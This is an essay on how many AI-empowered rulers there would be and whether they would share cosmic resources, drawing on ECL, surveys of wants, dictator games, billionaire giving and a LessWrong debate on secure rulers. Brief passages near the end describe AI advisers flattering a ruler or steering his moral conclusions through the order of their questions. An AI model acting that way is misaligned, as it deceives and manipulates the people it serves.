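A lone ruler might act as though he belonged to a much larger group if he thought rulers elsewhere in the universe reasoned as he does. This idea applies evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Oesterheld (2017) introduced in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

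The idea starts from a puzzle about two exact copies of one person in separate rooms. Each can take $1 or have $3 sent to the other. Whatever the other does, each copy is $1 richer for taking the dollar. But the copies think identically, so they will make the same choice. They get $3 each if they both send the money and $1 each if they both take it. Someone who treats his own choice as evidence of the other's will therefore send the money.

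A ruler could reason in the same way about civilisations too far away for him to affect. Some of them may have rulers who face a similar choice and think about it similarly. If he fills a galaxy with copies of himself, that is evidence that they are filling galaxies with copies of themselves, which he does not value. Spending the galaxy on flourishing lives would instead be evidence that they are doing the same, and he values such lives wherever they are.

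His choice then depends on a ratio that Forethought defines as the number of similar decision-makers who share his concern for others divided by the number who share his private aims. Giving is worthwhile if this ratio is at least 1/m. Suppose he values the shared good at a thousandth of his own projects, so the ratio must be at least 1,000, and a million similar rulers elsewhere value the shared good too. If a hundred of them also share his private aims, the ratio is 10,000 and he should give, but if ten thousand do, the ratio is 100 and he should keep everything.

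The number of rulers on Earth would hardly affect this ratio, so a sole ruler could have as much reason to give as each of five or a million rulers. He would also have no reason to free-ride, because keeping his galaxies would be evidence that the others were keeping theirs. Forethought thinks the ratio could exceed 10^30, which would be enough to persuade even someone who cared extremely little about others to give.

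All this requires a universe with a great many similar decision-makers, which is plausible if it is as large as many physicists think. The ruler must also care what happens in places he can never reach, and many people may not. Finally, he must accept that evidence about distant choices is a reason to act. Under causal decision theory, which many philosophers support, he should count only what his choice causes, and so keep his galaxies. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a set of replies to objections, argues that he should not be certain of that theory. Much more is at stake if such evidence does count, so even a modest chance that it does might sway him.

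The most doubtful assumption is that people who want different things for themselves make similar decisions. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, shows that nobody gains from such cooperation if they believe everyone else shares their values and circumstances. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that decisions may be linked much more closely among those who share values than among those who do not, probably even for superintelligent AI. The ratio could then be far too small to matter. The size of a closely related ratio is highly contested, according to *Cooperating with aliens and distant AGIs*, an introduction co-written by Chi Nguyen, who favours the idea. Forethought's own authors disagree about that size too.

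A ruler would also need to know what his distant counterparts value. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts the theory but considers the arguments that anyone could find this out, and work out what to do about it, very questionable. Outsiders would be unwise to rely on a ruler reasoning this way when so many conditions must hold. If only some people would reason this way, the number of rulers matters again. If one person in ten would give on these grounds, five independent rulers have a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such person, though he could give away only what he controlled.

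### When the shared aim is worthless or harmful

The condition for joint funding is the same whether the shared aim is kind or cruel. If five rulers each valued spending on punishing their old enemies a quarter as much as spending on their own projects, they would all gain from a deal to spend everything on punishment, though none of them would spend anything on it without one. Forethought lists excessive punishment among the harmful things that people might fund together, and vast nature preserves in space among the worthless ones. It would rather people spent the resources on themselves.

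Forethought does not expect bad aims to dominate, because most people's values do not directly oppose one another. This is less reassuring for a group that has just seized power, because its members may well have the same enemies. A million people chosen at random would have fewer enemies in common, but they would fund revenge even if their shared wish for it were much weaker.

The rulers could also agree on something good but narrow. They might all care about happy humans but not about other kinds of minds, and agree to fill the galaxies with people. Everyone now alive could be delighted with that, but if digital minds can get far more well-being from the same resources, most of the possible good would still be lost.

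## What is known about the values of rich and powerful people

The rates of altruists and expansionists used so far are guesses, and nobody can measure them directly. But researchers have asked people to choose among imaginary fortunes and watched them divide small sums of real money, and there are fairly good figures on how much billionaires give away.

### How much money people say they want

Economists often assume that people's wants have no limit. In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) tested this by asking 7,860 people how much money they would want in their absolutely ideal life. Each person chose one of several hypothetical lotteries with the same odds of winning and prizes that rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make the winner the richest person in the world. They used lotteries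 so that people would not be put off by the long hours, risky investments or crimes it might take to get so much (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*).

Between 8 and 39 per cent of people in each country chose the $100 billion. In 86 per cent of countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

This is better evidence of satiable values than people's apparent refusal of Posner's gamble. The larger prizes cost nothing extra and were just as likely, so anyone whose satisfaction grows linearly or logarithmically with wealth should have chosen the largest. People who chose $10 million apparently saw no use for more, or thought it would make their lives worse. Great wealth has drawbacks, such as publicity and the risk of kidnapping, but these would hardly affect a ruler with AI guards. The money was also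 imaginary, so people could appear modest without giving anything up.

The prizes were also tiny by cosmic standards. If wealth grows in proportion to energy, as in the earlier dictator example, the Sun's energy output would be worth about two trillion times the top prize. Many of those who chose $10 million could still have a weak desire that would determine their choices at that scale.

If the minority who chose the top prize of $100 billion were all expansionists, a random group of five people would include at least one expansionist 34 per cent of the time in the country where that choice was rarest, and 92 per cent of the time in the country where it was most common. But an altruist would also choose $100 billion. Bain reports that people who chose it were more likely than others to say they would use the money to help people. When they ranked their values, though, they put no more weight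 on helping others than anyone else did, and more on power, success and independence. Some of them may be altruists, while others may have given the most respectable reason for wanting to be the richest person alive.

People with unlimited wants are presumably more likely to gain power because they are more interested in it. If 20 per cent of people had unlimited wants and each of them were three times as likely as anyone else to become a ruler, about 43 per cent of rulers would have unlimited wants.

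The rate also depends on where the rulers come from. Almost 40 per cent of the Indonesian sample chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in the United Kingdom. Unlimited wants were more common among younger people and in countries where people accept inequality and emphasise group life more. China was an exception. Both attitudes are common there, but few people had unlimited wants, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* Gender, education and social class made little difference. The finding on class is mildly reassuring about the rich, but a survey of ordinary communities is unlikely to include many people with hundreds of millions.

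A separate worry is that new wants replace old ones as people get richer, so nobody stays satisfied for long. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno revisit a 16-year American dataset that other researchers had used to support this idea, and argue that those researchers relied on highly selective parts of it. The full dataset covers a representative sample of 11,865 people, so it too is mostly about people with ordinary incomes.

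### Dividing money with a stranger

The lottery survey measured how much people want for themselves. Economists measure how much people care about others with the "dictator game", in which one player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors* cites a meta-analysis of 131 papers in which players gave away 28 per cent of the money on average, and about 64 per cent of players gave something.

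Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied the price of giving, because a single division of a fixed sum cannot show why somebody gives. They had 176 economics students divide tokens between themselves and a stranger in eight or eleven problems. In one problem, each token was worth one point to the student and three to the stranger, and in another it was the other way round. Each point was worth ten cents. Nearly all the students chose consistently enough for a utility function to describe their choices, which is some support for describing rulers with utility functions too.

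About 43 per cent of the students fitted one of three simple types exactly. Andreoni and Miller assigned the rest to the closest type.

| Type of student | What the student does | Exact fit | Exact or closest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Keeps everything at any price | 22.7% | 47.2% |
| Equal-splitting | Makes both payoffs the same | 14.2% | 30.4% |
| Total-maximising | Gives the tokens to whoever gets more from them | 6.2% | 22.4% |

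The game measures how much weight a person gives to a stranger's money, but not how quickly his own wants fade as he gets more. It therefore does not distinguish linear from satiable values. A student who keeps $7.50 might want every galaxy or be satisfied with a modest amount, so the results do not show that the selfish students are expansionists or that the total-maximisers are altruists.

In the last of the five sessions, students passed on 8.5 per cent of their tokens when a token was worth four times as much to themselves as to the stranger, and 37 per cent when it was worth four times as much to the stranger. The stranger's gain relative to the student's loss was sixteen times larger in the second case, but the share given was only about four times larger. A ruler who learned that outsiders could benefit enormously from his spare galaxies might give more of them, but perhaps not enormously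 more.

The same session tested for spite. In one problem a student held 10 tokens, a stranger held 130, and the student chose what each token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. At ten cents the student got $1 and the stranger $13. At six cents they got 60 cents and $7.80, so the student gave up 40 cents to make the stranger $5.20 poorer. About 23 per cent showed jealousy or spite of this kind. The session had at most 38 students, so this is only eight or nine people, but it suggests that the kind of rivalry that would make a ruler claim galaxies he has no use for is not rare.

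In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits studied how future members of an elite would behave. They had 208 students at Yale Law School, which has produced presidents and Supreme Court justices, play a similar game, in which each dollar a player gave up brought a stranger between ten cents and ten dollars. According to The Practice's *Economic Inequality* (2015), they compared the students with 309 people aged 40 or under who were broadly representative of Americans.

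Fisman says in Boston University's *Why Money Flows Uphill* that more than 30 per cent of the Yale students kept nearly everything in every decision, compared with about 15 per cent of the general sample. Almost 80 per cent of the Yale students were "efficiency-focused", compared with just under half of the general sample. These people cared more about the total payout than about equality, so they gave more when giving was cheap and less when it was expensive.

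This second difference could help or harm outsiders. If digital minds can get far more well-being from a galaxy than humans can, a ruler who is unselfish and cares about totals has a reason to give them most of the cosmos, while one who cares about equality might not. But the ruler who cares about totals might also leave some people with nothing if that made the total larger. (The students were adding up dollars, and may not think about well-being in the same way.)

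Taken literally, the selfishness figures are encouraging. If 30 per cent of rulers would keep everything and each ruler had a protected share, 99.8 per cent of groups of five would include somebody willing to give. However, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, argues that games with money and political choices are "two different realms". Someone might play to win in the market and still favour redistribution through government, and the post cites the investor George Soros as an example. It also notes that the Yale students were playing with one another. Keeping ten dollars from a fellow law student does not prove callousness towards the poor. Still, students who favoured equality in the game were more likely to work for non-profit organisations later, so the game seems to measure something that lasts outside the laboratory.

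*Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts* describes an experiment that varied players' wealth, with the richest players having three dollars. It reports that players gave away more of a dollar when they were richer or when the other player was poorer.

### What billionaires give away

Billionaires can already buy almost anything that is for sale, so their giving is the closest available evidence of what people do once their ordinary wants are met. Forethought starts from total billionaire wealth of about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of that income.

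The wealth figure is about right. *AI boom helps fuel surge in global billionaire wealth, report says* (Boggs, 2026) cites the research firm Altrata's count of 3,795 billionaires in 2025, who together owned $15.1 trillion. The 5 per cent return looks low for recent years. *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire* (Mark, 2026) reports that the 400 richest Americans gained $1.4 trillion in twelve months, an increase of 21 per cent. If all billionaires' wealth grew at that rate, $50 billion would be only about 1.5 per cent of their gains.

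Even so, 6 per cent of income is more than the 2 per cent or so that Americans as a whole give to charity, although the two figures define income differently. Forethought sees very little correlation today between people's wealth and the proportion they give, and thinks the correlation might even be negative within rich countries.

The richest Americans differ widely in how much of their wealth they give away. A Forbes article reprinted by Graphic Online puts the lifetime giving of the 400 richest at 4.6 per cent of their wealth, down from 5 per cent a year earlier. Three-quarters of them have given less than 5 per cent, and 40 per cent have given less than 1 per cent. The Business Standard's *America's most generous givers* puts the 25 leading donors at 14 per cent at the end of 2025, their lowest share since 2021. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His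 Fortune* gives figures for Musk and the Google co-founder Larry Page, and Lake's (2026) *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* gives figures for Soros and the investor Warren Buffett.

| Donor or group | Share of fortune given away so far |
|---|---|
| Larry Page | 0.03% |
| Elon Musk | 0.06% |
| 400 richest Americans | 4.6% |
| 25 leading US donors | 14% |
| Warren Buffett | 30% |
| George Soros | 76% |

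Suppose five rulers each owned 20 billion galaxies and gave them away at these rates. At the rate for the 400 richest Americans, a ruler would give outsiders 920 million galaxies. At Page's rate, he would give them six million, or one for every 1,300 people now alive. So if people gave away the same share of a cosmic fortune as of an ordinary one, even the least generous billionaire in the table would give away enough for everyone now alive to live in great comfort. Achieving most of the good that cosmic resources could do would require at least one ruler as generous as Soros, and preferably several.

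A few people account for much of the giving. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, gave away $7.2 billion in a year, according to a report on the largest American donations of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). The 50 biggest donors in the country gave $22.4 billion (The Independent, *Top 50 US philanthropists donated $22.4 billion in 2025*, 2026). Only 19 of those 50 were among the 400 richest Americans, which surprised one contributor to a discussion in Fortune (2026), since the richest have the most to give. If rulers gave in the same pattern, most would give little and a few would give a great deal. Having several rulers helps most in this situation, because a lone ruler would probably be one who gives little.

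### Promises to give away half

Lifetime totals may understate how much people mean to give. The Giving Pledge, which Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates founded in 2010, asks billionaires to promise at least half of their wealth to charity, during their lives or at death. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Giving Pledge at 15*, tried to work out how many signers had kept the promise. They divided what each had given by the sum of those gifts and the signer's remaining wealth. (They treat a couple or family that signed together as one signer.)

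Of the 57 American signers from 2010, 14 had died. Among the living, only Laura and John Arnold had given away half their wealth, donating an estimated $4.76 billion and keeping $2.93 billion. The 32 original signers who were still billionaires had become 283 per cent richer since 2010, or 166 per cent after inflation. That figure understates the group's generosity because it leaves out seven signers who had dropped below a billion dollars largely by giving money away.

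Collins and colleagues work for the Institute for Policy Studies, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy describes as a progressive think tank, and they want tighter rules on charitable foundations. Lake reports that a spokesperson for the Giving Pledge called their report "misleading" for excluding gifts to foundations. But Collins and colleagues credited the Arnolds with gifts that went mostly to the couple's own foundation, so the count of kept promises does not seem to depend on excluding such gifts.

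Signers who have died are a fairer test of whether people keep the pledge, because it lets them wait until death to give. Of 22 Americans who had signed and then died, eight had given away at least half, though some of the other estates were still being settled. About 13 per cent of American billionaires have signed. If signers in general keep the pledge at the same rate as those 22, roughly 5 per cent of American billionaires will both sign and keep it. Five American billionaires chosen at random would then have about a 21 per cent chance of including at least one who does both.

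That 5 per cent estimate of the rate of altruists is crude. It leaves out generous people who never signed, such as Soros, and it counts everyone who gives half to any charity, including a museum or an old university. It is far above Forethought's example of 1 in 10,000, mainly because Forethought also requires an altruist to have the right moral views.

### Why the rich keep so much

A billionaire who gives nothing away may still have limited wants. If he wanted nothing beyond what a hundred million dollars can buy and had no particular concern for others, he might simply leave the rest invested. He would be easily satisfied as a ruler, but his giving record would look the same as that of someone who wants every galaxy. The giving figures mostly count against the more hopeful possibility that many billionaires have satiable wants and a faint concern for others. Such people should already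 be giving nearly everything away, so they appear to be uncommon among today's billionaires, unless they have some other reason to keep their money.

One possible reason is delay. Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) reports that the estate of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, paid out his $3.1 billion charitable bequest seven years after his death. Other donors are giving quickly but cannot keep up with the growth of their fortunes. Scott has promised to give away most of her wealth and has already given more than $26 billion, but she still has nearly $37 billion because her Amazon shares have risen so much. By Collins and colleagues' measure, she has given away about 41 per cent. The wealth of the original signers who are still billionaires grew by about 6.7 per cent a year after inflation, so they would have had to give away that much more each year to stop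 getting richer.

If a ruler had already claimed every galaxy within reach, his holdings would not grow faster than he gave them away, as some donors' fortunes do. But he might have no deadline for giving. Death sets one for today's donors, and most Giving Pledge signers who died still had not given half their wealth. A ruler who expected to live for a million years could keep putting off his gifts while sincerely intending to make them.

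Another reason to keep wealth is control. A founder who gives away shares may lose his say in the company, and donors often want a say in how charities use their money. Collins and colleagues estimate that 80 per cent of what the original Giving Pledge signers gave went to private foundations, which can hold money for years. In 2023, 44 foundations set up by living signers held $120 billion, and the median foundation paid out 9.2 per cent. Soros also gives through his own foundations, but Lake reports that by 2024 they had distributed $21 billion of the $32 billion he had committed.

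A ruler who mainly wants control could keep ownership of his galaxies and let outsiders live there. The outsiders might be very comfortable, but he might insist on deciding how they lived, much as some donors insist on deciding how their grants are spent.

Rivalry is a third explanation for low giving. Billionaires who give money away can drop in the wealth rankings, and Fortune (2025) describes Gates falling from fifth to twelfth on one list because he had given so much away. If rivalry is what holds billionaires back, their low giving is less reason to worry about a lone ruler, who would have nobody to outrank, than about several rulers. But the rankings would stay the same if everyone gave away half, so a joint promise to do so should appeal to people who care mostly about rank. Only 13 per cent of American billionaires have signed such a promise, the Giving Pledge. This is only weak evidence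 against rivalry as the main explanation, because the pledge is not binding and a signer who kept it could still fall behind those who had not signed.

Data on charitable giving also misses altruism that takes other forms. IBTimes UK remarks that billionaires routinely talk about saving humanity through AI or by colonising Mars. A billionaire who believes his rockets will do more good than any charity would rationally donate nothing, and his giving record would be the same as a miser's. Whether that should reassure outsiders depends on whether he is right about the rockets and whether he would still believe in them if they weren't making him rich.

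### Who would seize power

Today's billionaires are a reasonable guide to the values of people who come to rule by getting extremely rich, but people who take power in a coup may be quite different. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that people vary enormously in kindness, and that those willing to take over the world are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). He also worries that such a person might be vengeful or sadistic.

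How much this matters depends on how strong the selection is. Suppose that 1 person in 100 has these traits to a dangerous degree. If such people are twice as likely as others to become rulers, they will make up about 2 per cent of rulers, and a group of five rulers chosen independently will have a 9.5 per cent chance of including at least one. If they are twenty times as likely, they will make up about 17 per cent of rulers, and the chance for a group of five rises to 60 per cent. Nobody knows which multiplier is closer to the truth, because there are no past cases of people using AI to take over the world.

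There is some reason to expect weaker selection for ruthlessness than in the past. A conventional dictator has to outmanoeuvre rivals for years and must be willing to dominate the people around him. Seizing power with AI might depend more on technical understanding and on seeing early how much was at stake. Somebody with those qualities could have fairly ordinary values, or even be unusually thoughtful about the long-term future. How bad a ruler's values seem also depends on the standard used. A ruler could be much worse than ideal and still no worse than the average person, and Davidson thinks that people in general fall far short of their own moral standards.

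I find the argument for weaker selection plausible for a company founder who gradually discovers that nobody can stop him, but less plausible for someone who plans a coup.

Davidson argues, mainly about AI systems, that whether an agent seizes power depends less on its ultimate goals than on how far it respects laws, property and other people's freedom. This applies to people too. An altruist without that respect might take over the world to end poverty. So a coup does not necessarily select for selfish goals, but it probably selects against easily satisfied people, because they have little reason to risk prison or death for galaxies they do not want.

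Suppose, as before, that 5 per cent of people are altruists, 5 per cent are expansionists and the rest are easily satisfied. If easily satisfied people are a tenth as likely as the others to seize power, about a quarter of rulers will be altruists, a quarter expansionists and half easily satisfied. Under open claims, counting idle surplus as lost, the altruists' expected share is then 26 per cent with one ruler and 49 per cent with five, up from the original 5 and 20.5 per cent. But if dark traits also make expansionists ten times as likely as altruists to seize power, having five rulers instead of one raises the altruists' expected share only from about 8 to 9 per cent.

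These calculations assume that every ruler set out to rule, but a coup usually has a leader and followers. The leader may be ruthless, while the followers may have joined because they were useful, loyal or afraid of being on the losing side. Some followers could be easily satisfied and would never have tried to seize power themselves. If one expansionist leader rules with four such followers, the outsiders' share depends on how the group divides resources. Under open claims, the leader takes whatever the followers do not want, and outsiders get nothing. If each of the five instead has a protected fifth, and each follower keeps 1 per cent of the total and would slightly prefer outsiders to have the rest of that fifth, outsiders get 76 per cent.

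## Whether secure power would change what rulers want

A ruler with AI guards and AI medicine might hold power for centuries, long enough to become a very different person. His goals when he took power may then matter less than his goals after living safely for a long time with a superintelligent adviser.

Seth Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that security would make most rulers kinder. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) The essay grew out of a debate with the user cousin_it on the forum LessWrong, and the two still disagreed after exchanging drafts for a month. Both would rather that nobody built an AI that obeys one person or a few, but cousin_it expects such an AI to lead to a terrible future and Herd expects a good one.

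### The case for a secure ruler

Herd accepts that power and cruelty have usually gone together, but he attributes the cruelty to competition for power. All rulers so far could lose their positions, and many risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they did. Herd thinks people behave worse under threat and become worse people if the threat lasts. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safer than anyone has ever been, so Herd expects him to become a better person over time.

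Bad information has also done a lot of harm. A Soviet regional party chief once promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. An honest AI could have warned Khrushchev. Herd believes that under dictators, famines caused by mismanagement have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has.

Herd thinks greed explains much of the rest. King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber, and Russian nobles squeezed their serfs hardest when the nobles faced ruin. A ruler whose machines produce everything would gain nothing by exploiting people. He could make everyone richer than a king by telling his AI to do it, so he would need only slightly more goodwill than ill will. Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under one secure ruler at 90 to 99 per cent. Most of the remaining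 risk is that the ruler is a truly horrible person.

These figures are guesses. Herd says he has spent limited time on the question, that the psychological evidence supports his view only indirectly, and that he learned about serfdom by asking AI models.

Also, only some kinds of ruler could be generous while giving up almost nothing they value. Herd asks "how many galaxies can one person enjoy alone?", which assumes that the ruler's values are satiable. A ruler with linear values, who values each additional galaxy as much as the last, might still provide for everyone's comfort, because that takes a tiny part of one galaxy and does a great deal of good. But slight goodwill would not make him give up the rest.

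Herd's standard for a good outcome is closer to comfort than to achieving most of the possible good. He calls a future good if the people living in it and many thoughtful people today would approve of it. He expects the ruler to keep a large share of cosmic resources for personal projects, and accepts that this might be a tragedy compared with the best possible future.

### What past rulers can tell us

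According to cousin_it, people have usually fared worse the more absolute their ruler's power was. Leopold treated the Belgians well while his agents terrorised the Congolese. The comparison is useful because it involves the same man in the same years. But he was less accountable to the Congolese and had more to gain by exploiting them, so the case fits both cousin_it's explanation and Herd's.

The treatment of Native Americans is cousin_it's closer parallel for a ruler who needs nobody's labour. The early United States didn't need them as workers and drove them off land it wanted. Herd attributes this to greed as well, and says a ruler with superintelligent help wouldn't need to take anyone's land. That is true of an easily satisfied ruler, but an expansionist would still want the matter and sunlight that outsiders were using, just as the settlers wanted land.

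A third example is India, where famines killed many millions under British rule and, cousin_it says, stopped after independence. If so, Indians benefited from gaining power over their own government, not from the British becoming kinder. Outsiders under AI-empowered rulers could not gain such power.

One commenter summed up Herd's essay as "the real dictatorship has never been tried" and argued that ordinary evil consists of harming others for a small gain, so having a motive does not excuse past rulers. Herd replied that even powerful people usually have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough once cruelty brings no profit. The reply covers material profit, but a ruler who once hurt people for small gains might still hurt them for amusement or status, which keep their value however rich the ruler becomes.

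Another critic thinks power itself makes people sadistic, and cites Robespierre. But Robespierre governed during a war and a revolution, surrounded by enemies, and died on the guillotine. Herd's theory about fear explains his cruelty at least as well. No ruler has yet been both all-powerful and safe, so we cannot tell from history how much of rulers' cruelty came from power and how much from fear.

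### The wish for admiration

Many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them. A commenter in the debate expected a secure dictator to feel the same, and to shape culture and opinion so that people kept admiring him. Herd agreed that he would still want admiration, but thought this desire far less dangerous than the fear of being overthrown and tortured. It might even help outsiders, because the simplest way for a ruler to be popular is to give people what they want.

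That works only if the ruler wants admiration from people who already exist and are free to withhold it. As cousin_it points out, a ruler with vast resources could create new favourites and discard the people he started with. He might design minds that adore him. If each new admirer pleased him as much as the last, his vanity would give him a reason to take every galaxy. Herd thinks that most rulers would consider it evil to control people's minds for praise, and that forced praise would lose much of its appeal. But a ruler might feel less guilty about creating minds that had never felt anything but devotion.

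A ruler might also harm people while trying to help them. cousin_it gives the examples that a ruler with strong ideological views could impose conversion therapy on gay people or try to create a New Soviet Man. Herd worries about a basically good ruler who never accepts that AI systems can have feelings that matter, even though he gains nothing from the mistake.

### Whether the ruler would listen

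Herd expects much of the improvement to come from honest advice. The ruler hears critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and asks his AI whether they have a point. If he wanted the AI to flatter him, he would have to ask it to, and Herd thinks he would remember having asked. Ordinary self-deception is easier because people don't notice themselves doing it.

cousin_it says that rulers have always wanted yes-men and will want the same from AI. He points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what the government does with it. A ruler with a flattering AI could gradually come to see other people as less important, or even less real. Herd concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to ask his AI for flattery.

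Comfort could also leave a ruler with no wish to change. A commenter argued that people often improve themselves only after entertainment and shopping have failed to make them happy, and that a superintelligence could supply distractions that never fail. The commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, faces difficulty only when he requests it, and so probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself.

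Herd finds it unlikely that anyone would settle for an unimaginative future and never reconsider. If a ruler had a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of starting to reflect seriously on his values, he would have a 97 per cent chance of starting within a century. But the same commenter noted that he might first change himself in a way that makes reflection impossible. If the daily chance of that were 1 in 1,000, he would have only about a 1 in 11 chance of ever reflecting, even if he lived for ever.

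Even a ruler who reflects may reach whatever conclusions his AI adviser steers him toward. The commenter thought that today's AI systems tend to encourage people to make their beliefs consistent, perhaps because of who builds them. Another system might truthfully tell the ruler that he would be happier if he studied Confucianism, Christianity, or a religion an AI had invented to be as appealing as possible. People often answer a moral question differently depending on what they were asked just before, so an adviser could influence a ruler's conclusions by choosing the order of its questions. The AI's designers may therefore affect the future more than the ruler's character does.

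### How long it would take

Philosophers sometimes imagine a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. In 2018 MacAskill suggested that ten billion people might debate these questions for 10,000 years. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) has the impression that thinkers in the field now take seriously the idea that AI could shorten this to weeks or months. He objects that AI can speed up only the learning of facts, and that changing what a person cares about still takes human time.

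If Torges is right, rulers may know almost everything about the galaxies long before their values improve, which by Herd's own estimate would take decades or centuries. The most important decisions, such as who owns which galaxies and what the first probes will build, could come much sooner, and a ruler who became kind after a century might be unable to undo them.

A lone ruler can at least take time to think, since nobody else will claim the galaxies in the meantime. If several rulers could claim galaxies by settling them first, any who spent a century thinking would lose some to those who settled them at once. Giving each ruler a protected share would remove this pressure to hurry.

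### More altruists and more expansionists

Suppose the rulers have time to reflect and do so. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought expects reflection and wealth to make linear values more common. Reflection may persuade a ruler that a good life matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs, which tends to produce altruists. As he grows richer, the want that fades most slowly comes to dominate, and this can make him an expansionist as easily as an altruist.

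Herd says that secure reflection would "purify" a ruler, meaning that the ruler's beliefs and values would become more consistent with each other. This could hurt outsiders. For example, somebody who gives away 2 per cent of his income out of habit might realise that he has always cared more about something else and stop giving. Herd makes the more general point that greater consistency is very bad if a person's values are bad on the whole.

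The table shows how much this could matter. Before reflection, 5 per cent of possible rulers are altruists, 5 per cent are expansionists and the rest are easily satisfied. Reflection then gives all the easily satisfied rulers linear values, making some altruists and the others expansionists. The figures are the average share that altruists or outsiders get under open claims.

| | One ruler, surplus otherwise idle | Five rulers, surplus otherwise idle | One ruler, surplus otherwise left to outsiders | Five rulers, surplus otherwise left to outsiders |
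|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 5% | 20.5% | 95% | 79.5% |
| One in ten becomes an altruist | 14% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Half become altruists | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nine in ten become altruists | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Once the rulers have reflected, none are still easily satisfied, so the average depends only on the ratio of altruists to expansionists, not on the number of rulers.

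Whether outsiders gain from reflection depends on what easily satisfied rulers would otherwise have done with their surplus. If they would have left it idle, outsiders under a lone ruler gain as long as reflection turns some easily satisfied people into altruists. Under five rulers, it has to turn more than about 17 per cent of them into altruists. If they would have let outsiders have the surplus, the threshold for five rulers rises to about 83 per cent, and outsiders under a lone ruler cannot gain on average.

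Herd is optimistic about the ratio. He expects that most people who reflect long enough will arrive at roughly "libertarian utilitarianism", which would respect everyone's freedom and promote their well-being while reserving plenty for the ruler's own projects. A commenter thought this far too specific to be likely. Forethought was surprised how many readers of its essay's drafts shared something like Herd's hope. They believed that even a global dictator would have a good chance of discovering what is truly valuable and pursuing it.

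Forethought doubts this, partly because people today agree mostly about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Once everybody has plenty of these, they will have to choose between ultimate aims. A life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become a featureless state of bliss, which would horrify someone who thinks a good life means pursuing and achieving one's goals. Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start at the same spot will still be close together after each walks ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles.

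The existence of a correct morality would not necessarily help either. It might seem so alien that a ruler who learned what it required would not want to obey it, or a ruler might prefer not to find out. Forethought gives the example of someone who buys their partner a birthday present even though they may suspect that, after endless reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger. If there is no correct morality, people who start from different intuitions have even less reason to reach the same moral views.

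Two altruistic rulers could therefore disagree completely about what to do with their galaxies. Even if both became utilitarians who care only about pleasure, they might disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of mind should have them. Each might then regard the other's galaxies as nearly worthless. This disagreement hardly matters for people now alive, since either ruler would look after them. It matters a great deal if the goal is to achieve most of the possible good, and this difference in standards explains much of the gap between Herd's optimism and Forethought's doubts. MacAskill expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve only 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value on average, though his estimate also covers futures without a dictator.

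### Equals who disagree

Herd thinks that several rivals with separate AIs would be more dangerous than a lone ruler, because each would feel threatened and come to believe whatever justified fighting the others. But he thinks a small cooperative group that shares one AI would probably be safer than a lone ruler, as long as none of its members can gain from a power struggle. The group would roughly average its members' wishes, so one horrible person would not get full control.

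The safety Herd describes comes from rulers deciding together. Suppose each potential ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being horrible, which is within Herd's range. A lone ruler then has a 5 per cent chance of ruining everything. If five independent rulers decide by majority vote, the chance that most of them are horrible is only 0.12 per cent. But if each of the five controls a protected share, there is a 22.6 per cent chance that at least one horrible person can do as he likes with a fifth of the cosmos.

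Sharing power with other rulers could also change what a ruler wants. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* argues that someone who seizes power alone may end up surrounded by people who depend on him completely and are afraid to argue for different values. Another ruler does not depend on him and can tell him he is wrong. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from increasing the number of rulers from one to somewhere between 10 and 100, so a group of five would get only part of it.

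The argument is strongest if Herd is wrong about honest AI. A ruler who has told his AI to flatter him needs to hear from people he cannot reprogram, while one who regularly asks his AI for its harshest criticism may learn little more from his fellow rulers. But the flattered ruler can still avoid the others, and Forethought says the benefit depends on rulers spending time with one another instead of retreating among flattering AIs and friends without power. The rulers would also have to argue before they moved to galaxies millions of light-years apart.

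A ruler with unusual values might also notice something the others had missed. For example, most moral views might focus on conscious experience and overlook another kind of good that the rulers would want to pursue if they knew about it. A ruler who already cared about it could use AI to develop the best case for it and persuade the rest. Outsiders could try the same, but they might lack the computing power, fear offending the rulers they depend on, or find that no ruler took them seriously.

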